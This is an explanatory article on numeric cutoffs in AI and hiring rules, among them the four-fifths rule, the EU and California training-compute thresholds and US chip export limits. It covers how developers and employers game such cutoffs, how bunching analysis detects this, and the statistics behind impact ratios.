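# Numeric bright lines in AI rules and how developers game them

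## What a numeric bright line is and where AI rules use one

A numeric bright line is a rule whose legal or policy consequence depends on whether a measured number is above or below a fixed cutoff. Several of the main AI rules take this form. Governments in the United States and the European Union use such lines to identify hiring software that may discriminate, AI models that may be dangerous, and computer chips too powerful to sell to China. Some AI companies also use them to decide when a new model is fit for release.

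The four-fifths rule, a US guideline from 1978, sets a cutoff of 0.8 for the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8, but not one above it, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on one group. Suppose two hiring tools each screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and each passes 500 of the men. One tool passes 395 women, for a ratio of 0.79 (39.5% over 50%), and the other passes ten more, for a ratio of 0.81. The employer using the first tool may have to prove that it picks out people who can do the job, while the employer using the second probably will not.

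### The five parts of a bright line

A bright line consists of a quantity, a counting rule, a cutoff, a consequence and someone who does the measuring.

The quantity is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to observe. EU and California lawmakers worry about what an advanced model might do, but they measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends this choice on the grounds that compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, and that outsiders can verify it early in a model's life. The paper also calls compute an imperfect proxy and recommends it only as a first filter, followed by closer tests of the model to determine which safeguards it needs. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law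 firm Mishcon de Reya, similarly describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

If the quantity does not exactly match the underlying worry, the line will be over-inclusive (catching cases outside the rule's purpose), under-inclusive (missing cases within it), or, often, both. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on the most advanced AI models, acknowledges that its line could become under-inclusive. Its opening findings state that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further legislation.

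A counting rule determines what goes into the number. California's rule counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Counting only the original run would give the same model a lower total. For chips, the US measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers processed. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, and so does one that performs 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. In hiring, the ratio depends on who counts as an applicant and on whether the employer calculates it for a single test or for the whole selection process.

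How a rule treats a value exactly at the cutoff depends on its wording. California's law covers models above 10^26 operations, so a model at exactly 10^26 is not covered. Chips must score less than 21,000 TPP to get the more lenient export review, so a chip at exactly 21,000 does not qualify. The four-fifths rule covers ratios below and above 0.8 but leaves a ratio of exactly 0.8 unassigned.

Cutoffs also result from bargaining. A California Assembly committee analysis records an amendment that set a revenue cutoff at $100 million to spare smaller startups; the enacted figure is $500 million. The choice of number can greatly change a law's reach. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used public estimates in *Toward a Federal Framework* to count three models above 10^26 FLOP as of May 2026, and about fifteen more between that and the EU's cutoff of 10^25.

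The party with the most to gain from a favourable result usually does the measuring. Employers keep the hiring records. Developers add up their own training compute, and a developer whose model meets the EU's condition must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *Article 52*. Chip exports to China are the main exception. Exporters supply the figures, but before each shipment a US-headquartered laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must confirm them on a sample it chooses.

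### Four legal effects

The remaining part, the consequence, varies most from rule to rule. A number can set a hard limit, trigger further duties, create a rebuttable presumption or define a safe harbour.

A hard limit forbids whatever lies on the wrong side of it, and US chip controls come closest to one. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, offers case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must stay under 21,000 TPP and under 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the exporter must meet conditions on supply and security. Other applications face a presumption of denial. Officials can still approve them, but the law firm Fenwick describes refusal under such a presumption as almost certain. Even for a chip under the line, the exporter still needs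 a licence and may not get one. A lower set of cutoffs determines whether a chip falls into the controlled category at all. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists these as 1,600, 2,400 and 4,800 TPP, alongside limits on performance density (roughly, TPP per unit of chip area).

Crossing a trigger brings new obligations but is not itself forbidden. California's law has two triggers, one based on training compute and one on revenue. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when releasing a new model. A frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. One with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A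 company whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations has none of these obligations, whatever its size. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

When a number creates a rebuttable presumption, the presumption holds unless someone produces good enough evidence against it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and such a model counts as posing systemic risk. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, based on criteria in an annex to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, such as the number of parameters,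 the size and quality of the training data and the kinds of input the model accepts.

The four-fifths rule is a softer presumption, again with exceptions in both directions. Under the current wording from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the US agency for workplace discrimination, a ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the gap between selection rates of 50% and 40.5% is far too large to put down to chance, so the tool at 0.81 could still be found to have an adverse impact.

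The same guidelines contain a limited safe harbour, a provision that protects anyone who meets its conditions. If an employer's whole selection process shows no adverse impact, the federal agencies will usually not take action over a single component of it. An employer could in principle use screening software that disproportionately rejects one group, make up the difference at the interview stage and face no agency action. The protection covers only the agencies' own enforcement, and private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, the federal statute behind the guidelines. The protection may not last, though the statute would remain. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to rescind the guidelines, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* the proposal has since gone to the White House for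 review.

Company policies are harder to place. The research group METR, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists twelve developers that have published policies for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Some of these policies contain a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards, and a test score may be what shows that a model has reached it. A score can also act as a limit on release. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes a criterion from the August 2025 policy of xAI, the maker of the Grok models: a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model makes statements that contradict its own beliefs. The post objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks at issue, which is a complaint about the quantity more than about the cutoff. (xAI has since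 issued a new framework, effective 30 June 2026.)

Such numbers begin as a company's voluntary commitments. California's law requires a large frontier developer to describe the thresholds it uses, comply with its own framework and make no materially false statement about its compliance. The state's attorney general may therefore enforce some of these cutoffs against the companies that wrote them.

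| Line | Number | Main legal effect | Who measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule (US hiring) | Impact ratio of 0.8 | Soft rebuttable presumption, with a limited safe harbour | Employer |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Rebuttable presumption that brings further duties | Developer |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million in annual revenue | Trigger for duties, with more above the revenue line | Developer |
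| US chip exports to China and Macau | 21,000 TPP; 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | Close to a hard limit | Exporter, with a check by an independent laboratory |
| Company safety policies | A test score that the company chooses | Trigger for safeguards, or a self-imposed limit on release | Usually the company |

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a provision like the 10^26 line a rule. A rule sets out in advance what a duty requires, so whoever applies it later only has to establish the facts. Under a standard, such as "reasonable care", a court or regulator decides what the duty required in the circumstances once a case arises.

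Most of the laws in the table combine bright lines and standards. California's law includes the figure 10^26, but its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk uses a standard, exempting statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The EU's basic test is also a standard. It asks whether a model has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", and the 10^25 figure is a quicker way to answer that question.

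### How a case ends up on the favourable side

When a regulator finds a hiring tool at 0.81, or a chip or model just under its limit, the product could have got there in five ways.

1. Real reduction of the harm or risk. An employer drops a height requirement that the job never needed, more women pass, and the ratio rises from 0.79 to 0.90.
2. Lawful redesign that leaves the harm or risk in place. A chipmaker lowers the one specification that the export rule counts and keeps the chip nearly as useful for training AI.
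3. Manipulation of the measurement. An employer discourages 100 women whom its tool would have rejected from applying, so that 395 passes out of 900 replace 395 out of 1,000, and the ratio climbs from 0.79 to 0.88 without one more woman getting through.
4. False reporting. An exporter certifies a memory bandwidth of 6,400 gigabytes per second for a chip that runs at 7,000.
5. Coincidence. A small firm hires 6 of 12 men and 5 of 12 women, for a ratio of 0.83, when one woman fewer would have made it 0.67.

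Gaming a bright line means getting on the favourable side of a cutoff, lawfully or not, while leaving the underlying harm or risk largely unchanged. Lawful redesign, manipulation and false reporting all count. Actually reducing the harm or risk does not count, nor does landing on the favourable side by coincidence, even if that leaves a dangerous product outside the rule. A developer that stops training a capable model at 9 × 10^25 operations because it ran out of money has not gamed California's law, even though the law doesn't cover the model.

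The categories overlap. A chip with a lower TPP is slower at some tasks, so the same redesign can be partly a reduction in risk and partly an evasion, in proportions that people will dispute. Legality doesn't fully separate the categories either, because redesign in this sense is lawful by definition and a false certificate is unlawful, but manipulation can be either. The four-fifths guidelines address one form of manipulation directly. If an employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged one group from applying, the agencies may find adverse impact despite a passing ratio.

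A regulator cannot tell from the 0.81 alone which of the five produced it. To distinguish redesign from coincidence, the regulator needs evidence about intent, such as internal documents, a change of specification soon after a rule came out, or bunching, which is an unusual concentration of cases just on the favourable side of the cutoff.

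## How gaming of a cutoff works and how it is detected

The incentive to game a cutoff depends on how the burden changes when someone crosses it. Economists who study taxes call a cutoff a notch if crossing it brings the whole burden at once, and a kink if crossing it changes only the charge on each further unit. An ordinary income tax bracket is a kink, because the higher rate applies only to income above the bracket's edge. California's line at 10^26 operations is a notch, because a developer that goes one operation over it takes on every duty the law places on frontier developers.

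### Who moves and who stays put

Suppose a law imposes $10 million in reporting, audit and legal costs on every developer whose training run exceeds 10^26 operations. Each developer has planned its most profitable training run, so shrinking that run loses it money. A small cut loses very little, because the last few operations barely affect profit, but the loss grows faster than the cut. If the planned run uses x × 10^26 operations, suppose that cutting it back to the threshold loses the developer $250 million × (x − 1)².

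A developer planning a model at 1.05 × 10^26 operations loses about $0.6 million by cutting back to the cutoff and saves $10 million, so it cuts back. At 1.15 × 10^26, cutting back costs $5.6 million and is still worthwhile. At 1.2 × 10^26, the loss equals the saving, and the developer is indifferent. A developer planning 1.3 × 10^26 would lose $22.5 million, so it trains the model as planned and complies with the law. As a result, models cluster at the cutoff, none fall between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^26, and larger models stay the same size.

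Replacing the fixed cost with a charge of $50 million for each 10^26 operations above the line turns the notch into a kink. The developer at 1.2 would still owe $10 million on its planned run. But every developer above the line now trims its run by at most 0.1 × 10^26, because any further cut loses more than it saves. The developer at 1.15 cuts to 1.05, and the one at 1.3 to 1.2. Only those planning between 1.0 and 1.1 end up at the line, and no gap opens above it.

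Developers also gain more by moving when there is a notch. The developer at 1.05 gains about $9.4 million by moving under the fixed cost, but only $1.9 million under the charge. Moving is rarely free, so the size of the gain affects who moves. If replanning a run costs $3 million, nobody moves under the charge, because the most anyone can gain is $2.5 million. Under the fixed cost, everyone up to about 1.17 still moves.

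Real taxpayers often ignore kinks. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, examined American tax returns and found bunching at only two kinks. Taxpayers bunched at the income where tax first falls due, and only the self-employed bunched at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners. But people sometimes mistake a kink for a notch and react too strongly. Gelber and Jones report evidence of this among Americans subject to the Earnings Test, which reduces Social Security benefits for people who earn above a limit.

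### Measuring the excess

To measure how many cases have moved, a researcher needs to know what the distribution would have looked like without the rule, and nobody can observe that. The bunching method estimates it from cases too far from the cutoff to have reacted. The researcher sorts the cases into narrow bins, fits a smooth curve to the counts while leaving out the bins near the cutoff, and extends the curve across the gap. The excess is the observed count minus the count on the curve. Dividing the excess by the expected count per bin lets the researcher compare cutoffs in crowded and sparse parts of the distribution.

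Suppose that a costly labour law applies to firms with 50 or more employees, and that the counts, again invented, are these:

| Employees | Firms expected from the curve | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 102 | 112 | +10 |
| 48 | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| 49 | 98 | 208 | +110 |
| 50 | 96 | 36 | −60 |
| 51 | 94 | 50 | −44 |
| 52 | 92 | 62 | −30 |
| 53 | 90 | 74 | −16 |

The curve predicts 300 firms just below the line, but there are 450. Dividing the excess of 150 by the average of 100 expected firms per bin gives 1.5, so the law has added as many firms below the line as would normally fill one and a half bins. This suggests that a typical firm will give up about one and a half employees to stay under the line. The bins above the line are missing 150 firms, which supports this interpretation because the extra firms should have come from there.

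Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, point out that people or firms in a range just above a notch would be better off in every respect at the cutoff. Any that stay in that range must have failed to notice the rule or found it too hard to adjust. If 50 employees falls in that range, the 36 firms that remain at 50, or 37.5% of the expected 96, did not respond. The other 62.5% did, so without such obstacles the excess would have been 1.5 / 0.625, or 2.4. Kleven and Waseem regard this correction as a lower bound, because firms further above the line have less to gain by moving and can be stopped by smaller obstacles.

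### Evidence from tax returns

Kleven and Waseem studied Pakistan's income tax, which had an unusual number of notches because moving into a higher bracket raised the rate on a person's entire income. For the self-employed, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so earning one rupee over that line added about 7,500 rupees to the tax bill. Using about a million returns a year from 2006 to 2008, they found sharp bunching below every notch, with more bunching where the tax jump was larger. Among self-employed people who did not report round figures, the excess number of taxpayers below a notch was 16 to 44 times the number expected in a single income bin.

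In the income ranges where earning less would have left people with more money and more free time, 50 to 80% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners did not respond. Many people can therefore cluster just below a line even when most of those who would gain by moving there do not. The published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), adds that notches cause large responses even among people who are not very sensitive to tax rates.

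A 2008 reform allowed a direct comparison of notches and kinks, because it in effect replaced each of the wage earners' notches with kinks at higher incomes. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and any bunching at the new kinks was too small for Kleven and Waseem to distinguish from chance.

Kleven and Waseem also had to account for rounding. Almost 60% of the self-employed reported their income in even thousands, and the notches were at round numbers, so some people would have landed there for reasons unrelated to tax. Kleven and Waseem first analysed the people who did not round separately. They then analysed the full sample, using the clusters at round numbers where the tax did not change, such as 250,000 rupees, to estimate how much rounding to expect at a notch.

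Bunching is stronger evidence of gaming when it follows a cutoff that moves, because that is hard to explain as coincidence. In *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, Waseem studied Pakistani companies that had to pay either 35% of their profit or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was more. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover, and companies bunched at that figure in 2006, 2007 and 2009. When the government dropped the turnover tax in 2008, the excess fell from 4.4 times the expected count per bin to almost nothing. When it doubled the turnover rate in 2010, the point where the two amounts are equal moved to 2.86%, and the bunching moved there too.

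Bunching looks the same whether people changed what they did or only what they reported, but Waseem found a way to tell the difference. A company gains by overstating its costs until its reported profit falls to 1.43% of turnover. Below that point the turnover tax applies, and further overstatement saves nothing. The company's incentive to change its actual production at that point is tiny. For real changes in output to explain all the bunching, a 1% change in the return to producing would have to change output by 133%, so most of the bunching was false reporting. Pakistani wage earners, whose employers also report their pay, were more honest. Kleven and Waseem compared the earners' figures with their employers' and attributed about two-thirds of the response to real changes.

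### French firms and Japanese cars

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. In *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the cost of these laws, using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They added the laws to a standard economic model of why some firms grow larger than others, then calculated how large firms would be without the laws. They put the cost at the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Some of that cost comes from firms that legally stop at 49 employees and give up growth they would otherwise have found worthwhile. A developer that trims a useful training run to stay under a cutoff also gives up something worthwhile without breaking the rule.

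The Japanese case is closer to AI because the companies redesigned a product. Japan set fuel-economy targets that fell in steps as a car's weight rose, so a carmaker could get an easier target by making a car slightly heavier. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2018) used bunching analysis to show that weight had increased in response. Their data cover ten years and two changes in the regulations, according to *Working Papers*, a series from the energy-efficiency research group E2e. In an early draft, they estimated that 10% of vehicles were at the weight cutoffs.

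Heavier cars tend to burn more fuel, so the rule gave carmakers a reason to work against its purpose. Regulators used weight only to decide how strict to be, and carmakers changed it much as a chipmaker can change whichever specification an export rule counts. The cars were real and their recorded weights were accurate, so an audit would have found nothing wrong.

### Goodhart's law

Bunching is evidence that cases have moved. Once people are rewarded for hitting a number, it also tends to lose its value as a measure, which is known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of its origin, central banks had recently begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had followed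 national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between measures of money and national income had broken down, and the problem seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen.

Goodhart concluded that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke and based it on only limited observations. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997. Regulators who set a target like to see it met, so they may go easy on manipulation they notice. For example, an agency that boasts about how many employers pass the four-fifths rule would have little reason to ask how they passed.

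Developers have the most reason to game a bright line when their plans fall near it. A developer planning to use 10^24 operations has no reason to change its plans because of a cutoff at 10^26, and neither does one planning to use 10^27. Compute could therefore remain a good guide to ability across AI models in general but become a poor one for models just under the cutoff, which are the ones the cutoff is supposed to sort.

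*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a measure and a goal can fail. The paper starts with a regulator that cannot observe its goal directly and so permits whatever scores above a threshold on a proxy. The bright-line examples below are invented unless they refer to a study.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, the highest scorers will tend to be both good and lucky. Suppose a company may release a model only if it gives dishonest answers less than half the time on a test. The company tests five versions, all with a true rate of 52%, and releases the one that happened to score 48%. A second test of that version would probably give a score above 50%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls regressional Goodhart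 the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian statistics can allow for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids it. Both can be right, because a regulator can learn to expect less of a narrow pass without being able to tell which passes were lucky.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the pressure to score well on a measure produces cases where the measure no longer tracks what it used to. A compute line relies on past experience of how capable models trained with a given amount of compute are. A developer might keep compute low and put extraordinary effort into its training data instead, producing a model unlike any that the lawmakers had studied. The compute figure would be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to what the model could do.

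In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains students in test-taking, and their scores on two tests become less correlated. An AI regulator might do something similar by publishing practice questions for the safety test that its cutoff uses. Developers would train on the questions, and scores would rise whether or not the models had become safer.

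Adversarial Goodhart, the only variant that amounts to gaming, involves someone else with different aims. In one form, which Manheim and Garrabrant name after the cobra effect, the regulator offers an incentive and people find an unwelcome way to earn it. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. The Japanese carmakers fit this form because they changed a quantity that the regulators had treated as given. In another form, people make their own selection first, knowing how the regulator will select later. A vendor might build fifty hiring tools, discard those with an impact ratio below 0.8, and offer employers whichever of the rest is cheapest to run.

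The damage depends partly on the errors in the proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, which makes very large ones extremely rare, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If large errors are common enough, and more common than large values of the goal, a higher score goes with a worse result among the highest scorers. A stricter cutoff on such a measure could then make results worse even if nobody was trying to cheat.

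### Why bunching is hard to test for AI models

The bunching method is hard to apply to AI because there are so few models. Pakistan's tax authority supplied about a million personal returns a year, and even Waseem's smaller study of companies had 24,290 observations. The Center for Strategic and International Studies counts only about eighteen models above 10^25 operations, and its count relies on public estimates because developers do not always publish their training compute.

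Such data could settle little, as a hypothetical example shows. If twelve models fell between 2.5 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 operations, a range of four doublings, one might expect three in each doubling without gaming. If each model were equally likely to land in any of the four, six or more would land in the doubling just below 10^26 about 5% of the time by chance. Finding six there would therefore be some evidence of gaming if the figures were exact.

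Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. A model estimated at 8 × 10^25 might have used anything from 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26, and any of the six could be over the cutoff. The error can also hide real gaming. If six developers had all deliberately stopped at 9.5 × 10^25, the estimates would scatter from about 4.8 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26, and nearly half would probably fall above the cutoff. An outsider would see roughly three models on each side, as one would expect if nobody had reacted to the law.

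Even with better estimates, models may cluster for reasons other than gaming. Developers that buy similar numbers of the same chips in the same year will train models of similar size. Budgets and plans may also favour round figures, and 10^26 is as round as 300,000 rupees. Kleven and Waseem had data on hundreds of thousands of taxpayers, so they could compare one round number with another, but a dozen models are too few for much of a comparison.

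Economists disagree about how much the method can establish, even with plentiful data. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, show that the size of the pile gives no information about how responsive people are without some restriction on how they differ. The same pile could consist of many people who were already near the line and barely moved, or of a few who came a long way. They object that the method therefore depends on assumptions about people whom the researcher cannot observe.

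Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) show in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that real bunching usually spreads out around a cutoff, which makes it hard to separate from ordinary bumps in the distribution. AI developers might spread out even more than taxpayers, because a cautious developer would leave a margin for later fine-tuning and stop at, say, 7 × 10^25. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that standard methods overestimated bunching among charities, partly because one year's figure depends on the last. Marx instead follows the same organisations over time. That would make sense for AI developers, whose new models build on their old ones, but each has released only a few models near any given line.

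A change in the law would help detect gaming more than a better estimator would. Suppose California moved its threshold from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26, and developers that had repeatedly stopped just short of the old threshold began stopping just short of the new one. Coincidence would be a poor explanation, even with few models. Internal documents could settle a single case without statistics.

Chips are easier to study than models, because manufacturers publish specifications and anyone can work out how far a chip falls below a limit. Hiring tools could supply far more data, since many employers could each calculate a ratio, but the employers hold the records. Small applicant pools would also create clusters without any gaming, because the ratio at a firm with few applicants can take only a few values, one of which may be just above 0.8.

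## How the four-fifths rule is calculated and what legal force it has

To apply the four-fifths rule, an employer needs two counts for each group: how many people applied and how many it selected. Dividing the second count by the first gives the group's selection rate, which goes into the formula:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

The rule is in section 1607.4(D) of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued jointly in 1978 after years of giving employers conflicting advice about hiring tests. It applies to any race, sex or ethnic group. Suppose an employer selects 60% of its white applicants, 54% of its Asian applicants and 45% of its Black applicants. Dividing each group's rate by the highest rate, 60%, gives 0.90 for Asian applicants and 0.75 for Black applicants, so only the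 ratio for Black applicants is below the 0.8 cutoff.

### Where the 80% figure came from

The figure is older than the Guidelines. Thomas (2009), in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, traces it to 1971 and the Technical Advisory Committee on Testing, a panel of 32 professionals assembled by California's Fair Employment Practice Commission. The commission published the resulting guidelines in October 1972. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found no mention earlier than California's in 1972. The first federal document they found is a 1974 memo that used the ratio to trigger closer scrutiny of government contractors.

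Watkins and Chen could find no official reason for choosing 80%. They quote an anecdotal account of the Californian discussions, in which one camp wanted 70%, another wanted 90%, and the committee compromised on 80%. The drafters had also wanted a statistical test as the main step, but the state's enforcement staff could not have run one. The drafters therefore settled on a simple ratio and agreed that no statistical test would be needed if the ratio passed.

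### Worked examples

Suppose a screening tool passes 90% of men and 75% of women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.83, above the 0.8 cutoff, but the tool rejects women 2.5 times as often as men (25% against 10%). Because the rule compares only selection rates, it is more lenient towards tools that pass most people than towards highly selective ones. Another group's rate can be up to 18 percentage points below the top group's if the top rate is 90%, but only one point below if the top rate is 5%.

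Another problem is that when there are few applicants, a single hiring decision can determine whether an employer meets the four-fifths threshold. If an employer with ten male and ten female applicants hires five men and four women, the ratio of their selection rates is exactly 0.8. Hiring one fewer woman would lower it to 0.6.

If a tool screens 10,000 applicants of each sex and selects 50% of the men and 41% of the women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.82. The tool passes the four-fifths rule, even though it selects 900 fewer women than men and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

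The ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. If it then advertises the job more widely to women and selects 12 of the 50 additional women who apply, the number of women selected rises to 54, but the ratio falls to 0.72. The Guidelines make allowance for such special recruitment, so the agencies need not count the lower ratio against the employer.

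### Testing for chance

Employers and courts usually pair the ratio with a test of statistical significance. The analyst assumes that the tool favours neither group and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the observed one, in either direction. If that probability is below 5%, the gap is conventionally called statistically significant. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, note that courts have also used thresholds of 10% and 1%.

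For large groups, the analyst can divide the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by luck:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A gap is significant at the 5% level if z exceeds 1.96. In the example with 10,000 applicants of each sex, the standard error is 0.70 percentage points and the gap is 9 points, so z is 12.8.

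For small groups, analysts use Fisher's exact test, which is calculated from every way the jobs could have been distributed among the applicants. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 65% of the time.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | How often luck would produce so wide a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
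| 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 65% |
| 100 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 50% and 35% | 0.70 | Almost never |
| 10,000 | 50% and 41% | 0.82 | Almost never |
| 20,000 | 50% and 49% | 0.98 | Just under 5% |

The rates in the second row come from Raghavan and Kim, who compare a firm with 100 applicants of each sex to a firm with ten of each. The gap is more meaningful at the larger firm, as they say, but even there it would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. The smaller firm hires three men and two women. If it hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would suggest discrimination against men.

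The ratio and the significance test disagree most often when the applicant pool is very small or very large. If the top group's selection rate is 50%, a ratio of 0.8 becomes statistically significant at about 190 applicants per group. With fewer applicants, an employer can narrowly fail the four-fifths rule and still plausibly attribute the gap to chance. An employer with many more applicants can pass the rule even though chance is no longer a plausible explanation. For a tool that selects only 5% of the top group, the number needed for significance rises to about 3,300 applicants per group.

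A significance test is not enough by itself either. With 20,000 applicants in each group, a gap of one percentage point is statistically significant, and software that screens for many employers can easily process that many applicants. Some courts therefore also consider practical significance, meaning whether the gap is large enough to matter. They sometimes use the four-fifths ratio to judge this, but often use other measures.

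### What the ratio proves in court

Under American disparate-impact law, a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent to discriminate. The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

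A case under the statute can go through three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

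The impact ratio matters mainly at the first step. Suppose a warehouse uses a lifting test that passes 80% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.5. The warehouse can still win if the job involves lifting the weights tested and nobody can suggest an equally good test that would pass more women. Another employer whose résumé software has a ratio of 0.85 could still lose if the gap is significant and the software rewards something irrelevant to the job.

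In 1979 the agencies described the rule as a "rule of thumb" and said they did not intend it as a legal definition. The Guidelines also disclaim its use in resolving individual complaints. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court noted technical criticism of the rule and said it had served courts only as a rule of thumb. A federal appeals court in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) called it a potentially "helpful benchmark" that courts should not treat as generally decisive. Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law that a court can find disparate impact when the ratio is above 0.8 and decline to find it when the ratio is lower. A low ratio can be enough to make an employer defend its practice, but courts have discounted low ratios from small samples.

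The four-fifths threshold still has practical force because an employer that falls below it may have to justify its selection process. According to the agencies' *Questions & Answers*, a process with adverse impact is unlawful unless the employer validates it under the Guidelines or justifies it in some other way that federal law allows. To validate a test, an employer produces evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the Guidelines, counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study that compares test results with later work. An employer with no adverse impact needs no such study. A small difference in the ratio can therefore determine whether an employer has to do this work, so an employer at 0.79 has good reason to look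 for a way to reach 0.81.

The law limits how an employer can reach the four-fifths ratio. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed others. The Supreme Court held that the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case, so discarding the results because of race was unlawful discrimination. An employer that adjusts results purely to improve its ratio could face a similar claim.

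### How the ratio became a software metric

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022), an earlier version of Watkins and Chen's paper, argues that computer scientists mistook the ratio for the law. Its main example is a 2015 definition by Feldman and colleagues, under which a dataset "has disparate impact" if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is at most 0.8 times the majority group's. Developers of popular software for checking AI systems for bias then adopted the metric.

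Under the Guidelines, a low ratio is evidence, but under the definition it is conclusive, regardless of business necessity or alternatives. The definition also covers any yes-or-no decision, although the agencies wrote the rule for employment. Watkins and Chen point out that federal fair-lending regulations never mention the four-fifths rule in this connection, so a bank does not satisfy any test in those regulations by using loan software that passes at 0.8.

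The metric also changes the denominator. It always divides by the majority's selection rate, whereas the Guidelines divide by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of the majority and 60% of a minority, the metric is 1.5, which indicates no problem. Under the Guidelines, the majority's ratio is 0.67, which is evidence of adverse impact against the majority.

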